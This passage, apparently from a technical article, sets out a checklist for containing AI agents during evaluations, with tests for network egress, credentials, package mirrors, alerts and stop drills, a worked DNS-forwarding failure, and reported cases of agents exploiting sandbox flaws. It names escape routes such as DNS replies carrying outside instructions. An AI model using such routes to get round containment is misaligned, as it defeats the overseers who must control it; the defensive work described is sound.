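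| 12 | Each run's credential ends with the run | Reuse one after a test run ends | Gateway log | Daily | Yes | Synthesis |
| 13 | The credential permits only listed actions | Try all other actions on dummy data | Gateway log | Every run | Yes | AC-6 |
| 14 | The sandbox holds no real API keys | Search files and environment variables | Scan result | Every run | Yes | A.CPCC-3 |
| 15 | Nobody can widen the boundary alone | Submit a harmless change with one approval | Change log | Monthly | No, but freeze rule changes | Synthesis |
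| 16 | The mirror serves only vetted packages | Request an unvetted dummy package | Mirror log | Daily | Yes | A.PS-2 |
| 17 | The mirror refuses uploads and administrative requests | Attempt both | Mirror log | Every run | Yes | Synthesis |
| 18 | The model gateway accepts only approved requests | Request another model, then use an outsider's key | Gateway log | Every run | Yes | SANS v1.3 |
| 19 | A violation triggers an alert | Stage one without warning staff | Times of violation and alert | Weekly | Yes, for all new runs | SI-4 |
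| 20 | The workload can't alter its records | Try to delete a log entry as root in the guest | Storage log | Weekly | Yes | COP.DIBS-1 |
| 21 | Records cover prompts, outputs and tool calls | Trace one harmless action through all of them | Linked entries | Weekly | No, but fix within a week | SANS v1.3 |
| 22 | Losing a monitor stops the work | Switch off a sensor on a test host | Launcher log | Monthly | Yes | Federal |
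| 23 | Staff can stop a run in time | Hold an unannounced drill | Time from alert to stop | Monthly | Yes, for all new runs | SANS v1.3 |
| 24 | A stopped run leaves nothing active | Search for its processes, credentials and files after a drill | Search report | Monthly | Yes | Federal |

Sager's question, "what do I do first?", also applies to this checklist. A lab that can start with only five rows should probably choose 1, 5, 13, 19 and 23, which test the direct route out, the route through the mirror, the credential, the alert and the ability to stop a run.

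Nine of the tests run before every job. If each takes five seconds, they add 45 seconds to a one-hour evaluation, or about 1 percent. False failures could be more disruptive. If each test wrongly fails once in 1,000 attempts, about nine of every 1,000 runs stop unnecessarily. At one in 100, about 86 do, and staff will be tempted to override the checklist. An unreliable test therefore needs repair almost as urgently as a broken boundary.

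### The example job fails a row

Suppose the lab runs the nine tests for the example job, and eight pass. The record for row 3 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Test | Look up `run-0812.probe.example` from the sandbox |
| Expected | No query at the lab's outside name server |
| Observed | One query after 0.2 seconds, from the cluster's DNS server |
| Cause | A software update turned on forwarding for unknown names |
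| Owner | Network team |
| Decision | Block this run and all others that use the same DNS server |

Row 1 passed because the sandbox itself contacted only the DNS server, which it is allowed to use. But the replies to DNS lookups can also carry data, so an agent could use them to receive instructions from outside, even if the job handles no secrets and DNS is too slow for stealing weights.

The network team turns forwarding off again and repeats all the network tests, because a DNS change can break a permitted connection or open another. It also has to find out whether earlier runs used the gap. Because the row 3 test runs before every job, the team needs to review only the period since the last pass. If the test ran weekly instead, at 1,000 runs a day, the team might have to review 7,000 runs.

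Labs will sometimes want to run a job despite a failed checklist item. Any exception should have a written reason and an expiry date, and the person who approves it shouldn't depend on the results of the run.

### Paperwork or a working system?

Many engineers distrust checklists because an organization can pass an audit with a well-written policy that nobody follows. NIST's assessment method doesn't entirely prevent this. NIST describes SP 800-53A, its guide to assessing controls, as a way to verify that controls are in place and achieve the desired results. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* lists the three methods as examine, interview and test. An assessor can gather a good deal of evidence for SC-7(5) by examining a firewall policy and interviewing its author, without sending any traffic through the firewall. NIST (2021) offered the draft procedures in machine-readable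 formats, but an automated assessment could just as easily collect documents as test the network.

Automated tests address much of this objection because they check the running system. The row 1 test, run from the practice targets as well as the sandbox, would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's outside evaluations. At OpenAI, the row 5 test would have failed before anyone knew about the flaw the agent exploited on July 9.

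The same tests would not have helped AISI, because its approved design allowed open internet access. A checklist can show that a system meets its requirements, but someone still has to decide whether the requirements are right. It is also easy to write checklist items for failures that have already happened, so success on these cases is little evidence that the checklist would catch the next failure.

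Automated tests can also become a formality. An engineer under pressure might block only the probe server's address, and row 1 would still pass. Changing the address at random makes this harder. The lab can also deliberately break a control on an empty test machine and check that the matching row fails. If the row still passes, its earlier passes didn't show that the control worked. Scripts also test only what their writers thought of, so a lab still needs supervised escape tests with a capable model.

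### Do such controls prevent breaches?

The evidence that the 20 controls reduce break-ins is thin. IT Governance's *20 Critical Controls & Consensus Audit Guidelines (CAG)*, a consultancy's page, reports the US State Department's claim that adopting them reduced its "measured" risk by 94 percent. That measure isn't a count of break-ins, and if it counts weaknesses that staff fix by following the controls, such as missing patches, it will fall whether or not attackers succeed less often.

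The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* lists attack techniques that least privilege should protect against, including stealing access tokens and creating new accounts. The mapping is a judgment about what the control should do and doesn't measure any reduction in breaches. A lab can still turn each relevant technique into a test in which the attempt should fail.

No published study appears to have measured the effect of such controls at AI labs, which are few and rarely disclose breaches. But a lab, unlike most companies, could run the same agent thousands of times in a sealed copy of its environment, with one control switched off in half of the runs, and count the escapes. If the agent escaped in 40 of 1,000 runs without the control and in 10 of 1,000 with it, the control would have prevented about three-quarters of the escapes. The result would apply only to that agent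 in that environment, so the lab would have to repeat the experiment for a more capable model. Red Hat's comparison of three pods was a small version of this experiment, with only one kernel exploit.
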